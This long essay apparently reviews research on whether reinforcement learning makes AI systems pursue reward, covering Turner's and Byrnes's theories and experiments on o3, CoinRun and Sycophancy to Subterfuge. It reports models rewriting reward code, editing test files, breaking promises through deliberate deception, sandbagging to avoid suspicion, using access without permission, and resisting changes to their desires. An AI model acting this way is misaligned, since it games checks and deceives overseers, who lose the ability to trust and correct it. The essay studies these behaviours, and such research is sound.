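Turner argues that training with reward will not usually produce what he calls a reward optimiser, an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without the reward. Such an agent would, for example, rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. In 2023 he added that his argument concerned model-free policy-gradient methods, which have no built-in model of the world.

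Suppose someone eats pizza with friends, and the taste sets off a reward in the brain. Learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to see my friends". These thoughts are about shops and friends, and the reward does not by itself create thoughts about reward. If the person had been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", learning would have strengthened that thought too, and enough such experiences could produce someone who cares mainly about reward.

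The robot learned in the same way. While it was putting rubbish in the bin, its network was responding to rubbish and bins, and the presses strengthened those responses. When it later works out what the button does, it can predict that pressing the button would make it more likely to press again, but nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that. Turner answers the question of why the robot wouldn't have been thinking about reward from the start by asking why it wouldn't have been thinking about blue walls, if the room had them.

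Turner also argues that a robot that cares about tidying would refuse to press the button, because it could foresee that pressing it would make the robot care about buttons, and then less rubbish would end up in the bin. The argument assumes that the robot can plan and understands its own training. Turner accepts that a robot that pressed the button by accident before it understood its training could learn to press it again. He would keep the button away from the robot until it had that understanding, as parents keep cocaine away from a child.

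Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, notes that the robot might take the reward button anyway, to stop people from changing what it cares about. If so, taking the button would not show that the robot wanted reward.

People are a difficult case for Turner. He thinks most people, if offered either pizza without pleasure or pleasure without pizza, would choose the pleasure unless they were really hungry. He concludes that people do care about such experiences for their own sake, but weakly and alongside other things. He also doubts that pleasure is the same as the brain's learning signal, so the example may not concern reward in his sense.

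### Convergence theorems and evolution

Convergence theorems seem to contradict Turner, because they give conditions under which a learning algorithm is certain to end up with a policy that gets as much reward as possible. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table with a value for every state. On each pass, it updates every state's value using the values of neighboring states.

Suppose a drug on the other side of the world gives a reward of 100, and taking it is the agent's twentieth step from home. Suppose also that γ is 0.9 and the best life at home is worth 5. After the first pass, only the state just before the drug has gained value. After 20 passes, the value has spread to home, where it is 100 × 0.9^19, or about 13.5. Because this is more than 5, the agent now sets off for the drug, although it has never tried it.

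The theorem requires the algorithm to update every state repeatedly, so an agent that learns from experience would have to visit them all, including those that would kill it. People do not try every drug, and Turner concludes that we can learn nothing about them, or about real-world AI systems, from the theorems. This is convincing for agents in the open world, but less so for an agent in a simulated game, which can die millions of times. If such an agent can reach its own reward button during training, we should expect it to find the button and learn to press it.

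A second objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for spreading one's genes but did not produce people who care above all about spreading their genes. Selecting for one thing also selects for everything that always goes with it. If a robot gets a reward only when it reaches a certain spot, and that spot has the only red object in the maze, training equally favours robots that want reward, robots that want to reach the spot and robots that want red things.

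The evolution example shows that an agent selected for something need not aim at it. That is all Turner uses it to claim, and it doesn't show that reward-seeking, in which an agent acts on its beliefs about what will earn reward, is unlikely. Our ancestors could hardly have aimed at spreading their genes, because they didn't know genes existed, but an AI system may know a good deal about its own reward and so could aim at it.

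### Agents that know about reward before they receive any

In 2022 Turner believed that an agent would first learn to care about things like rubbish or pizza, and that its aims would already be in place by the time it understood what reward was. He was considering robots that learn from scratch, and said that he had not yet analysed language models.

He has since withdrawn this argument. Before developers train a language model with rewards, they train it to predict an enormous amount of text, which includes explanations of reinforcement learning. The model therefore already has the concept of reward when reward training begins. If it reasons about what will score well, and the resulting answer does score well, training strengthens that reasoning. The text also describes many clever machines that chase reward, and a model that takes itself to be a clever machine might do the same.

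Turner now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it. He distinguishes it from reward hacking, which is getting a high score by an unintended route. A model that writes a test's expected answers into its program instead of solving the problem has hacked its reward, but may have done so without caring about reward.

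Training on many different tasks could strengthen thoughts about reward more than thoughts specific to any one task. Suppose that each success strengthens whichever thought came before it. On every task, a thought about reward comes before 1% of successes, and a thought specific to that task comes before the other 99%. If a model succeeds once at each of ten tasks, these successes strengthen the thought about reward 0.1 times on average, and each specific thought 0.99 times. With 1,000 tasks, they strengthen the thought about reward ten times on average, and each specific thought still 0.99 times.

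*Physics of RL* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a more detailed toy model. Reward-seeking came to dominate if the training was diverse enough, however rare it was at the start. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests the same reason: training may favour a single goal that applies everywhere because it strengthens that goal in more situations.

But the calculation works equally well for any thought that helps with every task, such as "do what the user asked". It therefore favors pursuing reward over tidying or writing sonnets, but not over obedience. For training to favor pursuing reward over obedience, some tasks would have to reward the model for pleasing its grader (whatever scores its answers) at the user's expense. Finding out whether language models actually pursue reward takes experiments, such as those of Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues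 (2026).

### Agents that plan

Some agents do optimise an estimate of reward. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, is rewarded for winning, and it looks ahead through possible moves and favours those that lead to positions it rates as likely wins. Developers can get something similar from a language model by having it write many answers and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest.

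AlphaZero optimises reward only within the game, and would not press a button that gave it reward directly. Its model of the world represents the board and pieces but not the computer that records the score, so it can't plan to change the record.

Turner's restriction to model-free methods does not entirely avoid the problem, because such methods can produce an agent that behaves as if it had a model. If only the left of two levers gives reward, policy-gradient training teaches a simple network to choose left. If we then stop the training and make only the right lever give reward, the network keeps choosing left, like the mouse at the empty dish.

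Suppose we give a second network a memory, let it see its recent rewards, and train it while the rewarded lever changes from time to time. When we stop training and switch the rewarded lever again, the network tries the old lever a few more times, gets nothing, and changes to the other, even though its weights stay the same. The training method had no model of the levers, but it produced a network that keeps track of which one is rewarded.

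A network that uses recent rewards to choose a lever is an exception to the idea that reward matters only during training. It is less clear that the network aims at reward. It may be using recent rewards as information about which lever works, since in training a reward always meant that the lever had worked. To test this, we would have to separate the reward from the working lever, for example by showing the network a false reward for a lever that no longer worked.

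### Desires in a learned critic

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, begins with planning agents, which he thinks are more like people. His *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes an agent that has a model of the world and learns to estimate how good things are. The agent cannot use its reward function to evaluate a plan it is only imagining. It has to learn what is rewarding from the rewards it receives, as people do when they find that they like a film even more the second time. It therefore judges its plans by learned estimates, which Byrnes calls its desires.

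He compares the whole system to an agent with a demon in its head. The agent, DEDRA (for "desire-driven agent"), starts with no desires and makes plans to satisfy any it acquires. The demon can see the reward signal and edit the desires. If DEDRA desires something with a strength of 10 and it brings a reward of −5, the demon finds a discrepancy of −15 and weakens the desire. The demon knows nothing about the world, so it follows rules of thumb, such as editing the appeal of whatever DEDRA was thinking about at the time.

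The demon stands for the learning rule, and the discrepancy is the prediction error. With a step size of 0.1, the desire would drop from 10 to 8.5. Over time, the demon moves DEDRA's desires towards the reward function, so DEDRA and the demon together tend to get more reward. But only DEDRA makes plans, and they are about candy or friendship.

DEDRA could come to desire reward itself if it was thinking about reward when an unexpected reward arrived. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead, which is a desire for more reward, all else equal, from a strong one, which leaves no other desires. He expects the weak kind, because many other things will also have received credit. Most people have the weak kind, to the extent that wanting to feel good is a desire for reward. They want to feel good, but wouldn't give up everything else for it.

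An agent can know about reward without wanting it even weakly. A child learns to want candy, and years later finds out that candy causes certain signals in the brain. By then the thought of candy already predicts the reward, so there is no prediction error to correct, and the thought of brain signals stays neutral. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers", and it is the same effect as blocking in rats.

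If candy already has a value of 1 and brings a reward of 1, the prediction error is 0, so the thought of brain signals gains no value. If the child had known about both from the start and paid equal attention to them, each would have ended up with a value of about 0.5. This is a reason to worry more about language models than about people, because a language model has read about reward before it gets any, so nothing else that predicts reward, as candy does for the child, can acquire value first.

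Finders keepers also fails when a reward is larger than expected. If the robot presses its button once and gets far more reward than tidying ever brought, the error is large and positive, so the button gains value.

The simple version of the demon can't explain why the rats rushed to the salt lever, since they had no new rewards to learn from. Byrnes therefore adds a second layer for people and animals, which makes a desire partly learned and partly innate. Learning trains a set of predictions, including whether a plan will lead to eating salt. An innate system then weights each prediction according to the body's current state. A rat short of sodium can want salt at once because the innate system has changed the weight, much as κ does in Zhang and colleagues' formula.

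### Too much shaping and too little

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) considers a future AI system with a brain-like design, in which learning continually adjusts the system's desires to match its reward function. If that function includes approval from people, then the better the system's desires match it, the more the system will be drawn to any method of getting approval, including kidnapping people's families to force them to give it. Wireheading is another such method. Byrnes thinks every reward function anyone has proposed has loopholes like these, and that learning will tend to find them.

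An obvious remedy is to stop changing the system's desires at some point but let it keep learning facts. Learning a fact is different from gaining a desire, since someone can learn that Kampala is the capital of Uganda without wanting anything new.

An agent may develop bad desires long before training stops. If people punish it when they catch it misleading them, it may learn to avoid getting caught before it learns not to mislead, because the punishment directly follows getting caught. Stopping training early would then preserve the desire to avoid getting caught.

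An agent can also act to protect its own desires. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he does not want to become someone who craves them. He calls this deliberate incomplete exploration, and Turner expects the same of the robot that leaves the button alone. Similarly, a man who has long campaigned for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that would make him blissfully content with the world as it is.

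An AI system that resists changes to its desires could protect good desires from corruption, but it could also prevent bad ones from being corrected. Byrnes expects this resistance by default in systems that care about the distant future, but not in every case. People often welcome changes in what they want as they get older, and some AI systems might too.

Shaping an agent's desires too little makes its behaviour harder to predict than that of an agent that maximises a known function, because the behaviour depends on which desires the agent happened to acquire before the shaping stopped. Byrnes considers this a minor problem.

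He is more worried about desires that depend on vague concepts. An engineer might find the concept of human flourishing inside an AI system and set its value permanently high. Sooner or later the system will meet a case where parts of the concept conflict, such as whether to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. A person would think about the case from several angles and see how each one felt. The AI system would have the concept but not the feelings that people use to extend it to new cases.

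A commenter disputes this in a reply published with the essay. The commenter argues that language models can already reason in detail about fairly unusual moral cases, and that much of human morality comes from culture rather than innate feelings, since for most of history people watched slaves suffer and did not object. If the commenter is right, an AI system could learn how to extend a moral concept from what people have written. Byrnes anticipated part of this objection. He thinks language models do well on strange examples because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, but that the future will contain situations nobody has written about.

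Byrnes's account fits planning agents better than Turner's does, and it explains how an agent can drift towards reward without aiming at it. But it depends on a design that keeps beliefs and desires in separate parts, which nobody has yet built in the brain-like form he has in mind. The researcher John Wentworth expects future systems to mix beliefs and desires in a single learned structure. Language models ordinarily run without a separate critic, so the account applies to them only if training has formed something like a critic inside the policy.

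### Reward as progress towards a goal

Engineers write reward functions for artificial agents, but nobody writes one for an animal. *Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield, 2019) calls this the reward paradox. The taste of an apple reaches the brain as an observation, like its colour, and the animal has to work out for itself that the taste is good.

They propose that reward is progress towards a goal. The brain keeps track of its current state and a desired state on several scales, such as food and water. If d is the distance between the two, then:

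reward = d before the action − d after it

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Its straight-line distance d from having enough of both is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A unit of water reduces d to about 4.24, a reward of 0.76, while a unit of food reduces it to about 4.47, a reward of 0.53. The animal should therefore drink first, though each further unit of water will earn a smaller reward than the one before.

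Juechems and Summerfield think people treat acquired goals in the same way. A student who decides to become a lawyer doesn't have to compare every future open to her. Once she has chosen the goal, she values whatever brings it closer, such as studying for an exam instead of going out.

In one experiment, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and were paid according to the number of whichever animal they had fewer of. They tended to choose the animal they were short of. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how much each choice restored the balance, regardless of how many animals the zoo had. The pay rule made balance the best strategy, so the experiment shows that people can pursue a balance when they are paid to, but not that they value things this way in ordinary life. Juechems and Summerfield also accept that people do some things purely for pleasure, such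 as eating more dessert when they are full.

The main difficulty is explaining where the goals come from. The wish to be a lawyer, unlike thirst, is not innate. In standard reinforcement learning, people would choose goals for the reward they bring, but this explanation is circular if reward is itself progress towards goals. Juechems and Summerfield point this out and admit that they do not know how the brain sets goals.

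De Font-Reaulx turns the problem into an objection. Acquiring a goal seems to be a kind of learning, and learning needs a standard of success. If that standard is itself an acquired goal, the person must have learned it by a further standard, and so on without end.

One way to stop the regress is to say that people adopt goals as means to their innate needs. But then the student doesn't want to be a lawyer for its own sake, and the goal-based view loses its main attraction. Another is to say that people pick up goals from friends and advertisements, or more or less at random. Juechems and Summerfield think that both happen, and copying a goal doesn't require a standard for judging it. But this doesn't explain how someone can later realise that a goal was a mistake.

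### Reward as evidence

In De Font-Reaulx's own theory, goals and cravings are both estimates of basic value, the hidden quantity that reward signals give evidence about, so new evidence can show that a goal was a mistake. Judging goals this way doesn't lead to a regress, because every goal is judged against basic value.

The theory also gives the robot a reason not to wirehead. When a person pressed the button, the press was evidence that the robot had done something worthwhile. If the robot presses the button itself, the press is misleading evidence, much like the effect of a drug. In a forum comment under the name paul dfr, de Font-Reaulx adds that such an agent should avoid irreversible actions because it might later learn it was wrong about what is valuable.

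Everitt and Hutter proved that an agent can treat reward as evidence and still wirehead. Their agent doesn't know which states of the world are good and uses its rewards to find out. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that a state in which it has altered its sensor is worth 1, and a 90% chance that it is worth 0. It predicts that the altered sensor will read 1 and that, after seeing this, it will believe the state is worth 1. If it judges the plan by this future belief, it will value altering the sensor at 1, as would an agent that simply wanted reward.

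Everitt and Hutter prevent the agent from altering its sensor by ruling out any action after which it expects different rewards from those that its present beliefs about value imply. In the example, the agent is certain that the altered sensor would read 1 but thinks there is only a 10% chance that the state deserves a 1, so it may not alter the sensor. They compare altering the sensor to opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes. Looking in the fridge can tell us whether there is milk, but deciding to look should not change how likely we think it is.

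The proof covers an agent that acts only once and whose sensor is accurate unless the agent interferes with it. How to give such an agent suitable initial beliefs remains an open problem.

De Font-Reaulx's argument against wireheading must therefore also assume that the agent recognises a manufactured signal and discounts it in advance. People often know that a drug is misleading and take it anyway. Their knowledge does not always affect the estimates that guide what they do.

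It is also unclear what makes a signal misleading. De Font-Reaulx holds that basic value doesn't have to exist outside the mind, and gives the example of Kurt, who does everything for the sake of holiness. We can explain Kurt's behaviour even if nothing in the world is holy. But if nothing is holy, no signal would be better evidence of holiness than any other. If a drug gives false evidence and a good meal gives true evidence, there must be some fact about what is worth having, and the theory leaves that fact unspecified.

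## Tests of whether trained AI systems pursue reward

Researchers have run tests like the one for the imaginary tidying robot on real AI systems. For each test, they had to find or create a situation in which reward and the things that usually accompany it do not occur together.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. The agent received a reward for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere after training, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

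Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. It differs from the failure in CoastRunners, where the boat circled because the reward function rewarded it for doing so. CoinRun's reward function was correct, but the agent learned a different goal from it.

Watching the agent in training could not have shown whether it was seeking coins or just running right. Both kinds of agent reach every coin, so they earn the same reward and training favours neither. If the coin had been elsewhere in 2% of the training levels and the runner had missed it each time, the coin-seeker would have averaged a reward of 1 per level and the runner 0.98, so training could have favoured the coin-seeker. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in a small share of training levels made agents much less likely to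 run past it.

The CoinRun experiment refutes the idea that an agent automatically aims at whatever its reward function rewards. It doesn't show whether an agent would aim at reward itself, because this agent had no way of learning that reward existed. Language models do know about reward, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) points out that what helped in CoinRun may not work for them. In CoinRun, engineers can move the coin so that they reward the agent for seeking coins and not for running right. They can't similarly favor a model that does what they intend over one that does what the grader rewards, because whenever the two behave differently, the grader rewards the second.

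### Cheating, and wanting a high score

Turner pointed out that a model can hack its reward without caring about reward. Højmark and colleagues add that a reward-seeker might never cheat if it believes that honest work scores best.

Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its actions. The grader may be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor that watches the model at work. The degree can vary with the situation, so the same model might reason about graders when it writes code and about the user when it chats.

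A model could seek reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals or gaining influence later. Either kind of model would try to please a grader that had power over it, but a model that sought reward only as a means would have no reason to continue once the grader lost that power.

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably distinguish the two motives. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that responded to almost any mention of reward by reasoning at length about the real purpose of the situation. The model speculated about what its testers wanted it to think they wanted, and its reasoning could support nearly any interpretation.

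Another way to test for reward-seeking is to see whether a model will change its own reward when it can. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 study by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious misbehaviour, from agreeing with a user's politics to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. The researchers then gave the model a new task with access to a mock version of the code that computed its reward. In about 33,000 trials, the model rewrote that code less than 0.2% of the time.

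The study showed that rewarding small kinds of cheating can lead a model to interfere with reward directly. But this happened rarely, even though the training rewarded cheating at every stage, which fits Turner's prediction that ordinary training won't produce agents that aim at reward. The low rate is weaker evidence about the model's goals, because a model that aimed at reward could still leave the code alone if it expected to be caught or never thought of changing it.

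### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research studied checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its reinforcement learning. In one example, a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt suggested that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

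They picked that example by hand, and such prompts make a poor general test. When they gave GPT-5.5 a prompt in which the grader would reward something other than what the user wanted, it treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. It might have done so to please the people it thought were testing it. Checking a model's written reasoning for mentions of a grader also misses some cases. In their tests of this kind, two o3 checkpoints mentioned a grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at one in 39–42%.

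The researchers therefore changed what the models believed before the test began. They had a language model write thousands of articles, memos, style guides and transcripts as though an invented claim were true, then trained o3 to predict this text. Models trained this way tend to treat the claim as something they know. The documents described only what people or graders preferred, because o3 might have imitated an AI system shown acting on those preferences.

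The claims mostly concerned programming choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, or whether to build a Python list with a one-line expression called a comprehension or a longer for-loop. If a model starts writing comprehensions after learning that its grader rewards them, it may be pursuing reward, or it may have inferred that users like them too.

This problem spoiled the first attempts. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law required comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership must support the law and began writing comprehensions, so the experiment could not show whom the model was trying to please.

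The solution was to teach each model about two parties that disagreed. One copy learned that the grader preferred comprehensions and users preferred for-loops, and another copy learned the reverse. Each trained on about 9,200 documents, half of them about each party. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated the gap:

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

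G is the grader, D is the other party, f is a habit such as writing comprehensions, and R is the share of answers that show the habit. If the first copy writes comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the user would have a negative gap. A model that had only a general preference for comprehensions would have a gap of about zero, because it would write them equally often in both copies.

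### What happened during o3's training

The researchers tested four checkpoints from a training run meant only to improve o3's capabilities, with no safety training. The other parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The law served as a comparison because a programming model has little reason to care about it. The researchers retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three habits, six pairs of parties and two opposite sets of beliefs.

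On average over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap between the grader and every other party grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The gaps between the other parties, such as users and leadership, changed relatively little. The grader gap clearly grew on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise, but results were mixed on ordinary programming exercises and on tasks with a moral dilemma.

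Later checkpoints might have learned the documents better. The small changes in the gaps between the other parties don't fully rule this out, because a model that gives equal weight to users and leadership will show no gap however well it has learned what each wants. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and several others separately, and found that none adequately accounted for the growth.

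They also tested whether beliefs about the grader affected honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
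| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues mostly report gaps in log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), because a rate R near 0% or 100% has little room to move. By this measure, the gap grew from about 0.7 at the early checkpoint to 4.2 at the late one. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's by about 68.

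The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it read any of the documents. This is what we would expect if it already assumed that graders reward finished tasks. In the second column it kept its promise 91% of the time, although it had learned that its developers wanted the task finished at any cost. Following the grader made it more honest in that case, so the results show that its honesty depended on the grader, not that it preferred to deceive. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator.

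### Checking the measure

To check that the gap measures what it is supposed to, Højmark and colleagues tested it on models whose aims they already knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's publicly released model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each version favoured the party it had learned to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points over users for comprehensions.

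On the other three sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the training, not the measure, because the original model had favoured the grader and the training did move it towards users. This is plausible, but it makes the size of any single gap hard to interpret. Some documents may also be more persuasive than others. A change in the gap from one checkpoint to another is better evidence, because both checkpoints are given the same documents.

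The researchers then tested two open models that Redwood Research had trained further, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. Redwood had rewarded both for any program that passed its tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. For comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had independently formed the impression that Kimi was slower to learn to seek reward.

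The documents did not cover editing test files, so the cheating models had learned more than how to do that. They had become more responsive to whatever they believed a grader favored, including a harmless style of code. Højmark and colleagues suggest that developers could watch for a growing gap during training as a warning that the grader is rewarding something the model considers unintended.

The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and it concerns checkpoints that had no safety training and that the public never used. The original gpt-oss-120b's 33-point gap shows that a released model can favour its grader too, but not that all of them do. Models often failed to recall the invented facts on more complicated tasks, so a small gap could mean either that a model doesn't seek reward or that it had forgotten what the grader was supposed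 to reward. Future models may also learn to recognise implanted beliefs.

Other models show related signs. The evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it would face. Højmark and colleagues describe how Anthropic's Claude Mythos accessed a task's answers without permission and deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. OpenAI reported that o3 and newer models reasoned more about the purpose of their tasks as capability training went on. This last finding is weaker evidence of reward-seeking than the contrastive experiment, because a model can think about its grader without trying to please it.

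### How a tendency spreads in training

Højmark and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to make models more reward-seeking, because working out what the grader wants is a strategy that scores well on almost any task. Recent mathematical work makes this argument more precise by treating training as a kind of natural selection. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for how the probability of each response changes. In simplified form, it is:

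change in π(i) = ηπ(i)f(i) + noise

π(i) is the model's present probability of giving response i, and η is the step size. The fitness f(i) adds up how well responses did across the training tasks, counting each by how much learning from it carries over to response i. A response can therefore spread because similar responses earned reward on other tasks. But the change is also proportional to how common the response already is, so a response that the model never gives can't spread.

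Biologists call an equation of this form a replicator equation and use it to describe how a gene spreads. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the idea to whole behaviours of a language model. The simplest version says that a behaviour's log-odds L change by a constant amount with each batch of training:

L after n batches = L at the start + ncg

The advantage g is how much more reward the behaviour earns than the alternatives, and c is a learning constant. Suppose c times g is 0.1. A behaviour that starts at 1% has log-odds of −4.6, so it reaches 50% after 46 batches. One that starts at 0.01% has log-odds of −9.2 and takes 92 batches. In theory, making the behaviour a hundred times rarer only doubles the wait, but a behaviour too rare to appear in training will earn no reward.

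The Beam developers fitted the learning constant on one training run and used it to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The predictions correlated well with the results (r = 0.79). They could also predict, from measurements taken before reinforcement learning, whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. They needed to know both the reward function and how common the behaviour already was, so neither the reward nor the starting policy alone was enough to predict what the trained model would do.

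The order in which a model discovers strategies may also affect what it learns. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which early differences between strategies grow. Two models with the same reward function could therefore learn different things if they started with different habits.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common in training. *Physics of RL* suggests that varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely to emerge, so task variety may be one such pressure.

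The calculation in the previous section gave a model more training as the number of tasks grew. Suppose instead that the model always gets 100 batches of training, and that it can succeed at each task either with a trick that works only on that task or by reasoning about what the grader wants. At first, it uses the trick 100 times as often. Each batch covers one task and multiplies the odds of both strategies by 1.05, but only the gain in reasoning about the grader carries over to other tasks. The table shows the result after training.

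| Number of tasks | Batches per task | Growth in the odds of each trick | Growth in the odds of grader reasoning | Odds of grader reasoning relative to a trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 132-fold | 132-fold | 0.01 |
| 5 | 20 | 2.7-fold | 132-fold | 0.5 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.1-fold | 132-fold | 1.2 |

The trick keeps its lead when there is only one task, but with 50 tasks the model practises each trick so little that reasoning about the grader overtakes it. In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, the boundary between these two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Each time reward-seeking is ten times rarer at the start, the variety of tasks must therefore grow by about the same factor for reward-seeking to still win.

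The example assumes that learning carries over perfectly between tasks, which is unlikely. If reasoning about a grader in programming did little to encourage such reasoning in conversation, varied training would favour it much less. The o3 experiment doesn't test the prediction either, because the researchers compared stages of one run without changing how varied its tasks were.

The previous section raised the problem that the same mathematics should favour any strategy that works everywhere, including doing what the user asked. The o3 results help with this problem. In o3, the grader gained influence relative to users, so the run did not strengthen both tendencies equally, possibly because some of its tasks rewarded answers that users would not have wanted.

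### Motives that look like reward-seeking

In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris published the behavioral selection model, which uses the same idea of selection to predict what AI systems will want. It describes a system as a collection of cognitive patterns, which they define as computations inside the AI that influence its actions (quoted in Betley 2026, *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*). An example is "if there is rubbish in view, grab it". A pattern's influence is the difference it makes to what the AI does.

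In this model, a pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. The outcome also depends on which patterns were likely to begin with. Wanting reward is one pattern that does well, but a model could instead want a later effect of its answers. An answer in training gets a score, the score changes the model, and the changed model may then work for millions of people. A model that wanted any of these effects would have a reason to please the grader.

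Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that such related motives fit much of the same evidence as reward-seeking. They would lead to different behaviour if someone broke the chain.

| What the model wants | If scores stop changing the model but still decide whether people use it | If scores no longer affect anything |
|---|---|---|
| A high score for its own sake | Still pleases the grader | Still pleases the grader |
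| To have its present tendencies strengthened | Stops trying to please the grader | Stops trying to please the grader |
| To have influence once people use it | Still pleases the grader | Stops trying to please the grader |

The contrastive experiment doesn't distinguish between these motives, because the invented documents described only what the grader rewarded. Researchers could adapt the method by teaching one copy of a model that scores affect its training and another that nobody uses the scores. A model might also have many separate habits that together earn high scores, rather than a single motive. But fixed habits would not explain why o3 changed its behaviour after reading about what a grader rewarded, unless one of those habits was to do what graders reward.

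### What the results mean for each view of reward

Not every trained agent has reward as its goal. The CoinRun agent did not go for the coin, and o3's tendency to follow the grader grew during training, which it would not have needed to do if reward had been its goal from the start. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that some language models learn to pursue reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of both its users and its developers, as we would expect of a model that was at least partly aiming at reward.

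Turner's claim that reward can shape an agent without becoming its goal still holds, and the replicator equations support it, since reward in them only makes existing behaviours more or less common. His prediction that ordinary training won't produce reward optimisers is harder to judge. He reserves the term for agents that would reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. Neither the model that breaks a promise to finish its work nor the one that switches to single quotation marks fits this definition, because the first gets both the task and the reward and the second gives up nothing. The checkpoint that answered 4 came closer, because it put pleasing the grader ahead of doing what the user had asked, but a single hand-picked answer doesn't show a reliable preference. The upward trend still weakens his prediction, especially for training without safety measures.

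Byrnes's account, in which learning keeps moving an agent's desires towards its reward function, fits the trend well. It can also explain the effect of the documents, which gave the model no reward and so probably changed its beliefs about how to please the grader but not its desire to please it. However, the experiment can't show that o3 separates beliefs from desires as Byrnes describes, because a single network that mixes them could behave the same way.

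The results count most against the hope that a model will treat reward as evidence about what is worth doing. If o3 had used the grader's preferences only as a clue to what its developers wanted, it would have followed the developers' preferences once it read them in the documents. De Font-Reaulx could reply that o3 may have thought the grader was the better judge of good code, and some of the documents did describe the grader's favourite style as a sign of expertise. That reply is much less convincing for the broken promises. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that its developers wanted honesty, called what it was about to do "explicit deception", and used the forbidden tool anyway because it expected to be graded on whether the tests passed.

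## What a reward model shows about values

The tests on o3 examined how a trained model behaved, but researchers can also examine the reward model that helped to train a language model. A reward model gives any answer a single numerical score. These scores can disagree with the trained model's choices even if the training works perfectly, so they don't directly measure what the trained model values.

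### Fitting scores to comparisons

Developers build a reward model from people's choices between two answers to the same question. They take a language model, add a small layer that outputs one number instead of text, and adjust the network until the scores predict those choices. Most developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(people prefer B to A) = 1/(1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

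Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that people will choose B half the time. If B scores two points higher, the prediction rises to 88%.

Lambert explains that training minimises a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the person's choice. If B scores two points higher than A, the penalty is 0.13 if the person chose B and 2.13 if they chose A, so a surprising choice changes the scores much more than an expected one.

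Predictions depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to both would change nothing. Since people compare answers to the same question, their choices also give no basis for comparing scores across questions. An answer that scores 4 on a question about cooking is not necessarily better than one that scores 1 on a question about grief.

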